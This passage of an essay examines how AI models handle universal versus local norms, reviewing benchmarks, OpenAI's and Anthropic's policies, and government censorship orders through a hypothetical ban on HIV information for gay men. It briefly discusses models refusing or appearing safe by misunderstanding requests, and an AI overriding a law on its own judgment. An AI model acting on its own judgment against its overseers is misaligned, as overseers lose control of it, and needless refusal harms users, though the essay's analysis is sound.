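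For each pair, the researchers measured how much more the model favored words like "acceptable" over words like "wrong" after the better phrase. They then ran the worse phrase again while copying in the output of one attention head, a component that carries information between words, from the run on the better phrase. If the verdict moved, that head had contributed to it. In each model they studied ten heads that an earlier search had picked out as moral, and calculated

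ratio = average share of the effect on moral pairs / average share on pairs about other norms.

Disabling the ten heads removed between a fifth and a quarter of the models' preference for the better phrase, and it affected the other norms at least as much as the moral ones. Across the 14 models, the ratio of the effect on moral norms to the effect on other norms was 1.00 when the prompt included the word "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't. A ratio well above 1 would have suggested that the models have components specific to morality. Instead, they apparently use much the same components to judge moral violations, such as cruelty to a child, and breaches of other norms, such as rudeness to a host.

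The models could still identify the relevant standard. When completing the phrase "is a matter of", they favored the standard that the human raters had chosen in 81% to 92% of cases, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Yet this information had little influence on their verdicts. Removing it from the eight smallest models weakened their moral judgments by 2% to 11%. In seven of those models, other judgments weakened less or not at all.

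A developer could use that information to sort norms, since a simple program can extract it from the model's internal state. But it would be risky to adjust a model's manners for each country and assume that its moral judgments will stay the same. When Liga and colleagues shifted the models' internal state in a direction computed from the other norms alone, moral judgments changed too. They did not test training on local etiquette, so it is unknown how much harm that would do. They also used short English phrases, and their main experiments did not vary the country or the authority involved.

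Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did vary the country in *ScopeBench*. They collected 975 norms that they class as universal, mostly from human rights treaties and existing tests of safety and ethics, and 2,348 that they class as specific to one of 49 countries. For example, the ban on torture is universal, while the rule against standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice belongs to Chinese dining etiquette. They had 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, label each norm.

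The models rarely labeled a local norm as universal, with error rates below 8%. Some models made the opposite mistake much more often. GPT-4.1 labeled 70% of the universal norms as local, and Claude Opus 4.7 labeled 23% of them that way. Six Llama and Mistral models labeled at least 97% of all norms correctly.

The results changed a lot with the prompt format. When the researchers named one country at a time and prompted the models to judge whether a norm was specific to it, the models almost never linked a universal norm to any country, but some linked as many as a third of the local norms to a wrong country. An agent's developers could therefore get quite different lists from the same model by rephrasing the prompt.

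The prompt for the labeling task also defined a universal norm as one that applies broadly across most human societies. That is the variation test, so a model could score perfectly and still miss a harm that every society accepts. Liang and colleagues dropped roughly a quarter of their candidate norms because fewer than two of three annotators confirmed the proposed label. Liga and colleagues also dropped pairs that seemed to involve two standards. Both choices make the experiments cleaner, but they probably remove many of the cases developers most need help with, such as spanking and rolling stops.

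### Whether models act on the difference

Labeling norms correctly is of little use if the model then ignores the labels. Liang and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.5, another OpenAI model, write 5,671 statements that got a norm's scope wrong, and had the 21 models judge whether each statement was accurate. GPT-5.5 then graded the answers. The models accepted between 29% and 51% of the statements, excluding one model that often refused to answer. How well a model had labeled norms was almost unrelated to how often it accepted these statements (r = 0.09, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

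| Error in the statement | Share of statements the models went along with |
|---|---|
| A universal norm presented as local | 44–87% |
| A local norm attributed to the wrong country | 41–71% |
| A local norm presented as universal | 2–17% |

The figures in the first row are less alarming than they look, although Liang and colleagues call these answers harmful. GPT-5.5 had instructions to present a universal norm as if it came from one culture or was unique to it. For example, it might write that Japanese tradition obliges people to return a lost wallet. A model that accepts this statement is wrong about where the rule applies, because other traditions have it too, but it doesn't advise anyone to keep the wallet. The experiment measures knowledge of where norms apply. It doesn't test whether the models would help someone break a universal norm abroad.

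*Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) compares a model's own moral verdicts with those of real populations. It uses 13 questions that appear in both the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, two large international opinion surveys. Each question names an action, such as dodging a fare or having an abortion, which people rate from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). The researchers put every question to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in each country's survey languages, ten times per language, and averaged the answers.

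The model's answers were closer to the reverse of what the two-part rule requires, which is that they vary least on questions about violence. The model condemned cheating on taxes, taking bribes, dodging fares and claiming benefits almost equally in every language, and more strictly than most populations did. People in nearly all countries strongly opposed political violence, but the model was generally more permissive, and its answers differed more between countries than people's did.

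On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, the model's answers clustered around those typical of rich Western countries, whichever language the researchers used. Nothing in the study suggests that the model had separated harm from convention, though a universalist might welcome its answers on some of these questions. Vicario and colleagues tested only one model, which is now old, and "political violence" is vague enough to mean different things in different languages. The comparison covers only questions common to both surveys, so it leaves out the World Values Survey's questions about men beating their wives and parents beating their children.

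People rarely ask a model for a rating from 1 to 10, so Cheng and colleagues used more natural requests. For each norm, they generated 40 prompts that differed in what the user wanted, how the norm came up and whether the country was named. One language model then picked out the relevant norms, and another checked the reply for violations.

Naming the country did not reliably reduce violations. Gemini's violation rate for norms between people fell from 22% to 16%, but GPT-4o's stayed at 15% and Claude's rose from 4% to 7%. No human experts had checked the language models' grading, so the small differences may not mean much. Cheng and colleagues classify norms along six dimensions, including the setting, the wording and whether law or custom enforces them, but none of the six covers what a norm protects. So advice to arrive at the wrong time for dinner and advice that got somebody hurt would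 each count as one violation.

### Training a model on local answers

Developers can also train a model to give each country's answers. In *CultureRL*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for nine countries, including Iraq, Turkey, Germany and the United States. They first searched the World Values Survey for questions whose most common answer differed between countries, then used GPT-4o to select those related to values. This left 62 questions on subjects such as gender roles, family duties and what is morally permissible. They turned each country's most common answer to each question into a statement of that country's norm.

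During training, a second model compared each reply with the country's relevant norms and assigned a reward:

- +1 if the reply supported at least one norm and contradicted none
- −1 if it contradicted any norm
- 0 if it was unrelated or evasive.

The base model was Qwen2.5-3B, which has about 3 billion parameters. A score of 100 means that a model's answers are distributed exactly like the population's. Training on Iraqi norms raised the model's score for Iraq from 71 to 86. Training on American norms raised its score for the United States only from 74 to 77, while a single model trained on all nine countries scored 85 for the United States.

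This training applies the variation test, since it includes questions because countries disagree about them. Zhao and colleagues describe no separate list of norms that stay fixed. If most people in one country accepted hitting children and most in another rejected it, the question could pass the filter, and the training would reward the model for approving of it in the first country. The filter would remove a norm that every country shares, so the training would not strengthen it.

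Adapting a model to local values can make it better or worse at recognizing abuse, judging by the one measure available. Zhao and colleagues tested how well adapted models detected offensive language, hate speech and bias in each country's language. Training on a single country's norms improved the scores for all nine countries, in Turkey from 47 to 57 out of 100. A simpler method, which adds survey-based value statements to the prompt, lowered all nine scores. Zhao and colleagues suspect that those statements conflicted with the aims of content moderation. Because the effect seems to depend on the method, developers who adapt a model to a country should repeat their safety tests afterward. Zhao and colleagues' test would not reveal whether a model that recognizes an insult still gives dangerous advice.

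### Scoring local adaptation and safety together

In 2024, Aakanksha and colleagues had people write harmful prompts in eight languages for the Aya red-teaming dataset and label each one "global" or "local". An agent may not relax its norms against the local harms, because a slur that only people in one country understand still hurts the people it targets. A model needs local knowledge to recognize such a slur.

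Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) score both abilities in *XL-SafetyBench*. They wrote 5,500 test cases for ten countries with the help of language models, and two native speakers per country made the final selections. Most of the cases are disguised requests for help with something harmful, which a model should refuse. One example is a fraud built around *jeonse*, the large deposit that many South Korean tenants pay instead of rent. The norm against fraud is the same everywhere, but a model that lacks information about jeonse may not detect the fraud in a request.

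The remaining 1,000 cases are innocent requests with a local mistake buried in the details. A user in Türkiye might want help organizing an event and mention in passing that leftover bread will go in the trash, which many people there find disrespectful. To get credit, a model has to point out the problem without a hint. The score is

cultural sensitivity = replies that point out the problem / replies that engage with the request.

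Choi and colleagues tested 37 models and found that the ones that resisted harmful requests well did not always notice local sensitivities. A developer therefore can't use one score to estimate the other. Among the 27 models built for particular countries or languages, those that gave in to fewer harmful requests also tended to give more irrelevant or incoherent replies (r = −0.81). Some of them apparently looked safe because they had failed to understand the request.

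*AdaCultureSafe* (2026) combines two scores into an F-score, a kind of average that stays low if either score is low. One score measures how accurate a model's knowledge of a culture is, and the other, called safety, measures how respectful its answers are. Both scores therefore concern adaptation to local norms, and a model could get a high F-score by speaking knowledgeably and respectfully about a practice that injures people.

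XL-SafetyBench has a milder form of the same problem. Its cultural cases include both local laws, such as those against blasphemy or insulting a monarch, and customs, such as not giving chrysanthemums in France because they are associated with death. A model earns the same credit for noticing any of them. That is partly reasonable, because a user needs to know about a law that could put her in prison, even an unjust one. But noticing a norm is different from enforcing it on someone else. To test the two-part rule directly, researchers would need cases like the Saudi rental desk, where a good answer shows that the model knows the local norm and still serves the customer, or at least tells her honestly what she risks.

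## Who decides where the line lies

A company can train a model to recognize a law against insulting the monarch, but it still has to decide whether the model should obey that law. Who makes such decisions can affect who gets hurt when the norm concerns harm, but it matters fairly little for coordination conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on. Sweden's parliament moved traffic to the right after voters had rejected the idea, and the roads worked about as well afterward.

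Suppose a country's parliament bans the "promotion" of homosexuality, and its regulator lawfully orders every AI assistant to withhold information on how gay men can avoid HIV and what their rights are if police arrest them. A 22-year-old man asks an assistant how to protect himself from HIV. A full answer would mention PrEP, a medicine that greatly lowers the risk of infection when taken as prescribed, but if the assistant follows the order, he may never hear of it. The developer, the government, an international body, the public and the man himself all have some claim to decide what the assistant tells him.

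### Developers

Developers train the model, so they can test a rule before anyone gets hurt and apply it in every country at once. OpenAI has published rules on how far it will adapt its models to individual countries.

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) presents localization as a service for countries that want AI suited to their own conditions but can't build a leading model. In a pilot in Estonia, a version of ChatGPT for students uses the local curriculum. OpenAI allows localization to change a model's language and tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts.

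Other limits come from the Model Spec, OpenAI's (2025) public document on how its models should behave. Some of the "red-line principles" it lists apply only to products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers.

| Promise | Every deployment | ChatGPT and other direct consumer products |
|---|---|---|
| No use of its models for severe harms such as torture, persecution or mass surveillance | Yes | Yes |
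| No use for targeted or large-scale exclusion, or for manipulation | Yes | Yes |
| Privacy for people who use the models | Yes | Yes |
| Easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information | Not promised | Yes |
| Openness about important rules and about changes due to local law | Not promised | Yes |
| No localization that overrides the Spec's binding rules | Not promised | Yes, except for legal compliance |

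OpenAI encourages businesses that build on its models to follow the last three as well, but doesn't require it.

The two-part rule draws a different line. OpenAI lets a country change the manner of an answer but not its facts, and separately rules out a short list of severe harms. Many norms concern neither facts nor those harms. For example, a model could state every fact about spanking correctly and still advise a mother to do whatever her neighbors do.

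The exception for legal compliance appears in the Spec of October 2025. OpenAI's statement of February 2026 repeats the promise about localization without the exception, but it also explains that when the law requires an omission, each response will state the type of information removed and the reason, without revealing the information itself. The two texts probably describe the same policy. Still, an omission can change the balance of facts even when every remaining sentence is true. The man might get accurate advice about condoms and testing, but only a notice in place of the part about PrEP, which is one of the most effective ways to protect himself.

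OpenAI revised the Spec on October 29, 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, compares the old and new texts and finds the red-line principles unchanged, so the exception presumably survived. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the new version adds guidance on following relevant social norms. OpenAI also removed most of its detailed style instructions, arguing that style should vary with the user's language, culture and preferences, but it kept a firmer requirement of objectivity. According to thezvi, the description of the Spec's highest-ranking rules now puts more emphasis on obeying applicable laws, which he considers a change for the worse. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's concession that its models do not yet fully reflect the new text.

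It is unclear how these rules apply to the man who asks about HIV. The order might count as targeted exclusion, which OpenAI rules out in every deployment, and the exception for legal compliance applies only to the promise about localization. But the order restricts a subject, not a list of people, so the government could argue that it treats every user alike. If OpenAI accepted that argument, the man would get a partial answer and a notice. Under the 2025 Spec, a model should also default to inaction when two of its highest-ranking principles conflict. Inaction is sensible when the alternative is helping someone build a weapon, but in this case it would give the regulator what it ordered.

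The main objection to letting developers decide is that nobody elected them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* warns that the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society. OpenAI can't entirely avoid this, because choosing the red lines and deciding whether a particular order amounts to exclusion are both moral decisions. OpenAI is also not a neutral judge. In a document on security for its program with governments, it lists among its aims an international coalition to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI".

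Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It contains a few absolute prohibitions, mostly on contributing to catastrophes such as biological attacks, and otherwise relies heavily on the model's judgment. Zvi Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character with OpenAI's emphasis on rules, and thinks the October revision may have widened the difference.

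Anthropic's constitution says that Claude should tell users what it can't help with, whatever instructions a business gives, so that they can look elsewhere. Claude should do this even if it can't say why. This notice resembles OpenAI's notice about omissions but is less informative, though it also protects people who use Claude through another company's product. Anthropic exempts some specialized models from the constitution, so a version of Claude built for a government might not have to follow it.

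Anthropic also observes that conscience and professional decency restrain people when the law fails to, and it wants Claude to provide a similar backstop if laws change for the worse. An agent with that instruction might tell the man about PrEP despite the order. But it might misjudge a reasonable law in a country it knows mainly from foreign newspapers, and it would repeat the mistake with everyone there who asked.

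### Governments

A government can claim an authority that no company has, at least if its citizens can vote it out and challenge its decisions in court. Germany, for instance, makes it a crime to deny the Holocaust in public. German voters can elect a parliament to repeal that law, and the country's constitutional court has reviewed it. Although Americans may dislike the law, a developer in San Francisco would need a very good reason to put its own view of free speech ahead of it.

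The case for deference is weaker when a government wants to control a model's political opinions. On the day OpenAI published its localization statement, Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that the company was working on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates. G42 is an AI conglomerate chaired by the UAE president's brother, who is also the country's national security adviser.

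OpenAI officials confirmed to Albergotti that the version was for the government's own use. The more troubling details come from unnamed sources, who told him that it would accommodate the UAE's political outlook and speech restrictions. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would follow the monarchy's political line. Details were still under discussion at the time. OpenAI also planned to keep offering the global ChatGPT in the country, with notices where Emirati law required it to omit something.

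OpenAI's later release notes don't show what became of the plan. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reprints entries from October and November 2026 about customers whose requests OpenAI processes in the UAE, but these describe where a model runs and don't cover its politics.

If the unnamed sources are right, users of the government version would have the least protection. OpenAI's promises about omissions and objectivity cover its own consumer products, which may not include a tool for civil servants. An official who used the tool to draft a leaflet for a public clinic could unknowingly pass its omissions on to patients. OpenAI also has a financial interest in keeping the UAE satisfied, because MGX, an investment company backed by G42, bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025.

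China sets its requirements by regulation. Interim measures in force since August 2023 require generative AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values", a set of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony, equality and democracy. They forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or undermines national unity. They also require developers to prevent discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, sex and health.

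A technical document from February 2024 shows how officials turn such values into tests. A developer prepares at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The developer also prepares at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history and ethnic groups, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. A model that refused all political questions would fail. The second test is a useful check on excessive caution, but it doesn't ensure that the answers are complete.

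In July 2025 an Ankara court blocked access to some replies that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had already posted. Prosecutors had begun investigating replies that insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, and religious values. Reuters described the order as Turkey's first such ban on access to an AI tool. The legal scholar Yaman Akdeniz said it covered about 50 posts. Some of the replies were crude abuse, and few people lost anything of value when they were blocked.

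The law behind the Turkish order is harder to defend. Insulting the president can bring up to four years in prison. A Turkish court gave Vedat Şorli a suspended sentence of more than 11 months for two Facebook posts. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favor and told Turkey to bring the law into line with freedom of expression. A chatbot that treated all criticism of the president as a possible insult would remove far more than 50 replies, and no judge would review any of them. The Ankara court at least ruled on particular replies that people could identify and dispute.

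### When a law speaks for the people it binds

Anthropic's constitution suggests three questions for judging whether someone holds power legitimately, and they also work reasonably well for judging laws. Did they gain the power through a fair process? Do courts, elections or a free press hold them to account? Do they act openly? A developer could also ask whether the people who bear the burden of a law were free to oppose it.

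The UAE does poorly on these questions. Its federal council is advisory, a limited electorate chooses only half the members, and roughly nine in ten residents are foreigners with no vote. Chinese officials published their AI measures in draft and softened several of them after receiving comments, but nobody can vote those officials out. Turkey has contested elections, but its law against insulting the president protects him from some of the criticism that elections depend on.

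Even a democratic law may not represent a minority's views. In 1988 the British Parliament passed Section 28, which banned local authorities from intentionally promoting homosexuality. The process was lawful and open, and gay people could vote and protest, but they could not stop it. Scotland repealed the section in 2000, and Parliament repealed it for England and Wales in 2003, after children who were 11 in 1988 had finished school.

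Section 28 explicitly allowed anything done to treat or prevent disease. Many teachers still avoided the subject of homosexuality because they were unsure what they could say. Developers could easily make the same mistake, since blocking a whole topic is simpler than working out an exception. If the regulator's order had a similar exception for health, an assistant that refused to discuss PrEP would do harm that the law didn't require.

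Without such an exception, the government has little authority over the answer the man gets, because a majority can't consent to infection on someone else's behalf. If gay men also risk arrest for organizing, parliament passed the ban without hearing from most of them.

A company still has practical reasons to obey. The government may block its service, fine it or arrest its local employees, who also deserve protection. These reasons may excuse compliance, but they don't show that the order is right or give the company a reason to conceal what it has left out.

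### International bodies

An international body could set rules that no single company or government controls. In November 2021, all 193 member states of UNESCO adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. It treats cultural diversity as a value but is based on human rights. It rejects the use of AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and states that any limit on human rights must be lawful, reasonable, necessary and proportionate.

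The proportionality test favors the man who asks about HIV. The order is lawful, but even if the government has a legitimate interest in public morals, it is hard to see how that interest requires keeping him ignorant of a medicine.

UNESCO's recommendation isn't binding, so a user who thinks his government has ignored it can't take the complaint to court. That may be partly why so many states adopted it, including China, Turkey and the UAE.

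The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh has argued for global governance of AI, partly because the technology and its effects cross borders. He recognizes serious obstacles: states guard their sovereignty and compete for advantage, cultures differ over values, and rich countries and large companies may dominate any global process. The United States, home of OpenAI and Anthropic, illustrates the first obstacle. It had left UNESCO before the 2021 vote, rejoined in 2023, and announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

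International courts can issue binding rulings. In *Bayev and Others v. Russia* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russian laws against promoting homosexuality among minors violated freedom of expression and discriminated against gay people. Russia argued that the laws protected public health, but the judges answered that objective information about sex and its risks was an essential part of preventing disease. They also refused to make a minority's rights depend on the majority's approval.

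The decision is about as close to the HIV case as a real one could be, and it clearly supports the man's side. It didn't help people in Russia for long. The Council of Europe, which runs the court, expelled Russia in March 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine, and that December Russia extended its ban to material for adults. A developer that wants more than its own opinion as a reason to resist an order can still use an international ruling as a guide. But it would then have to apply the ruling in countries that never accepted the court, where the government could fairly ask why European judges should decide.

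### Asking the public

IEEE left open which democratic procedure should settle conflicts over a system's norms. AI companies have since tried a few ways of asking the public.

OpenAI ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people for the February 2025 Model Spec, and acknowledged that these did not yet reflect broad perspectives. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a later survey of more than 1,000 people around the world, who largely agreed with the Spec. OpenAI changed some of the Spec where they disagreed. Its *Model Release Notes* mention the results in September 2025, when the company clarified its guidance on the limits of what a model may do and on how it should help people find the truth. The changes were modest, and OpenAI itself chose which disagreements to act on.

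In 2023 Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 American adults to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The resulting constitution, or set of principles, overlapped by about half with the one Anthropic was using. Anthropic trained a small model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias, and the two performed about equally well in mathematics and language. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its commercial Claude 3 models.

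That addition suggests that public input can catch something a company has missed about a minority. But a sample of 1,000 is a poor way to hear from a small group in a particular country. Suppose 50 participants come from the country with the HIV order, and 3% of its people are gay men. The expected number in the sample is 1.5, and the chance that it includes none is

0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 22%.

Those who do take part will be outvoted if every vote counts equally. Suppose two groups with different opinions make up 90% and 10% of the participants, and they vote on the statement "Assistants may withhold information about homosexuality." If 80% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller agree, overall support is

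0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73%.

Polis, the voting software in Anthropic's experiment, offers another measure, which rewards agreement across groups. In simplified form, it multiplies the groups' rates of agreement:

0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.

The statement scores low on this measure because the smaller group's opposition counts as much as the larger group's support. A protection proposed by the smaller group would also score low. If 95% of its members and 20% of the larger group want assistants to give gay men full information about HIV, the score is only 0.19. A constitution that required broad agreement would include neither statement, so the developer's default would determine what the man hears.

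The software also identifies groups by voting patterns. If gay participants vote like everyone else on most questions, it may not detect them as a group. A developer that wants to hear from them would have to seek them out.

### Individual users

The man could also decide for himself. He knows what information he wants, and learning about PrEP endangers nobody else. Letting users choose also means nobody has to decide which opinion represents a country when its people disagree.

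OpenAI's latest rules give users some of this control. Users may ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one because of who they are. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example in which self-described committed Democrats ask about a Supreme Court decision. The model should give them both sides' arguments unless they explicitly ask for a partisan account. By the same reasoning, a model that knows a user is devout shouldn't leave contraception out of a medical answer without saying so.

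Users nevertheless have little authority in OpenAI's system. The company sets the outer limits, businesses that build on its models give instructions within those limits, and users choose within the limits set by both. A government that commissions its own version might well have the same powers as one of those businesses. The man could tell the assistant to ignore the regulator's order, but under the Spec the assistant should still follow it.

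A more general problem with leaving the decision to users is that other people often bear the consequences. A father who wants help choosing a belt to hit his son with can't waive the norm on the boy's behalf. A user's choice counts most when the risk is his own, as it nearly is in the request for HIV information.

Even then, people can choose only among options they know about. Someone who has never heard of PrEP can't ask for it by name, and may not notice when an answer leaves it out. People who already suspect that the official assistant's answers are incomplete can sometimes run an openly available model on their own computer, and Albergotti expects governments to find such models hard to control.

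### Disclosure, appeal and a say for the people at risk

A notice about omissions gives users a reason to look further. To see how much it might help, let N be the number of men who ask about HIV in a year, g the share for whom a full answer would prevent an infection, and s the share who find the missing information elsewhere. The omission then leads to

N × g × (1 − s)

additional infections. Suppose 10,000 men ask and a full answer would prevent one infection for every 200 of them, so that 50 infections are at stake. The values of s below are also invented.

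| Response to the order | Share who find the information elsewhere | Additional infections in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Omit the information silently | 20% | 40 |
| Omit it with a notice | 60% | 20 |
| Omit it with a notice and win an appeal after six months | 60% | 10 |
| Leave the country, after which users switch to an assistant that omits it silently | 20% | 40 |

With these numbers, a notice halves the damage. It would do much less in a country that also blocks medical websites and closes clinics, because s would hardly rise. The notice's wording also matters. In Albergotti's hypothetical example, ChatGPT tells someone who asks about gay rights that the request violates the law in that country. A man who reads that may conclude that searching further is a crime. OpenAI promises to name the type of information removed and the reason, which is better because it describes a restriction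 on the assistant rather than an offense by him.

A notice can also leave a record that he asked. If the police can obtain the log or search his phone, the company may protect him more by storing less. The 2025 Spec forbids models from reporting people on their own initiative to enforce law or morality. OpenAI does sometimes refer users to the police after human review, but only for imminent threats of serious physical harm or other severe risks to public safety, and a question about HIV is neither.

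Google has tried both disclosure and withdrawal in China. In 2006 it opened a censored search engine there, which displayed a notice when results had been removed. In 2010, after hackers attacked its systems, it stopped censoring and redirected Chinese users to its Hong Kong site. This ended Google's part in the censorship, but most people in China kept using domestic search engines, which were also censored. Leaving is easiest to defend when a government demands that omissions stay secret, because a company that stayed would be deceiving users who rely on it.

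An appeal can remove the restriction, which a notice can't do. It helps most if the order doesn't take effect until a court has ruled. In the table, a six-month wait leads to ten infections even though the company wins. Often only companies can appeal, because the people who need the information may not know that an order exists or may not dare to come forward. But a company that wants a government contract may prefer not to sue the government.

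Both safeguards take effect only after someone has issued an order, but people at risk could also have a say beforehand. In 1983, a group of AIDS patients meeting in Denver demanded a part in every level of decision-making about the disease. In 1994, 42 governments at a summit in Paris formally supported greater involvement of people living with HIV. A regulator or developer that took that commitment seriously would ask such people, and others at high risk, to review an order before any assistant followed it. If attending a meeting could get them arrested, they would need to take part anonymously or through an organization abroad.

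Consultation alone would let the regulator hear objections and then issue the order unchanged. A veto would offer more protection, but its scope would have to be narrow, since every group could otherwise block whatever offended it. Gay men have a much stronger claim to veto the removal of information about their own health and legal rights than to veto how assistants discuss homosexuality in general. The rest of the public can tolerate an assistant that mentions PrEP to someone who asks how to avoid HIV.
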